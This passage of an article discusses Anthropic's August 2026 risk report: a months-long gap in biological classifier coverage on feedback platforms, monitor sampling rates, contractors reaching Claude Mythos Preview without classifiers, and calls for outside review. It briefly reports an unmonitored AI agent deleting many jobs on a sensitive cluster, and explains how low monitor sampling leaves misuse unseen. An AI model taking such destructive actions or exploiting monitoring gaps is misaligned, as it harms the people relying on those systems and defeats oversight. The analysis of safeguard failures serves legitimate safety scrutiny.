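There is no sign that anyone outside Anthropic knew about the real gap, so it may have been close to the harmless case. But people who want to misuse a model have good reason to look for ways around its classifiers. Mowshowitz says that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had literally gone around them. Anthropic's bounty programme could run for years without revealing that a whole group of users never faced the classifiers.

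Developers sometimes deliberately limit coverage to save money. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic's monitors sample its internal traffic. For one broad category, in which Claude uses tools through the company's programming interface, the main monitor samples 0.2%. If it sampled at random and made no errors, it would catch only one bad action in 500. That can be acceptable for frequent misbehaviour, because the monitor would have an even chance of catching at least one of about 350 bad actions, but it would be a poor way to look for a single dangerous answer about a virus.

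When traffic is not monitored, damage may be the first sign of a problem, and with biological weapons that would be far too late. In another incident from the August report, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

### The corrected risk estimate

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and the rating should have been low. The August rating is also low, so the apparent rise between the two reports is a correction.

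The correction came even though Anthropic thinks the gap probably did no harm. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us", and Mowshowitz agrees that this should be the main worry. An estimate that relies on several layers of protection has to allow for the chance that one of them isn't running somewhere. It is less clear how much one step on the scale means, since Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low".

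The gap ended in April 2026. Anthropic's footnote about hiring also covers only the period before April, which suggests that checks on workers have since become stricter.

In the same month, an outside tip led Anthropic to another failure on the feedback platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifiers in place to block harmful use. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It also reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Anthropic appears to have responded quickly both times, but its biology screen did not alert it to either failure.

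### Credit and criticism

Mowshowitz was grateful for the report and moderately reassured by it, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. That reassurance depends on Anthropic not having left out anything worse. Mowshowitz mainly complained about how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect before anyone notices.

ai.rud.is considers the accounts of incidents the most useful part of the report, because they make specific claims that could turn out to be false, whereas the risk ratings tell a reader little. The blog also argues that a gap of eleven months in a critical control, which silenced its own logging, is serious whatever the outcome. That seems right. A good outcome that depended on nobody exploiting the gap says little about how well the control was managed.

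The Next Web has called for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, has been able to request one for any risk report since April 2026, but it did not do so for the August report. METR did review part of that report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered only the risk that models themselves misbehave, and was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

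A review of that kind would be useful for biology, since it could test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence. But it would not have revealed this gap in February, because the February report was written without knowledge of it. Someone with access to the systems would have had to check which traffic the classifiers were running on.

Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies' screens have had similar gaps.
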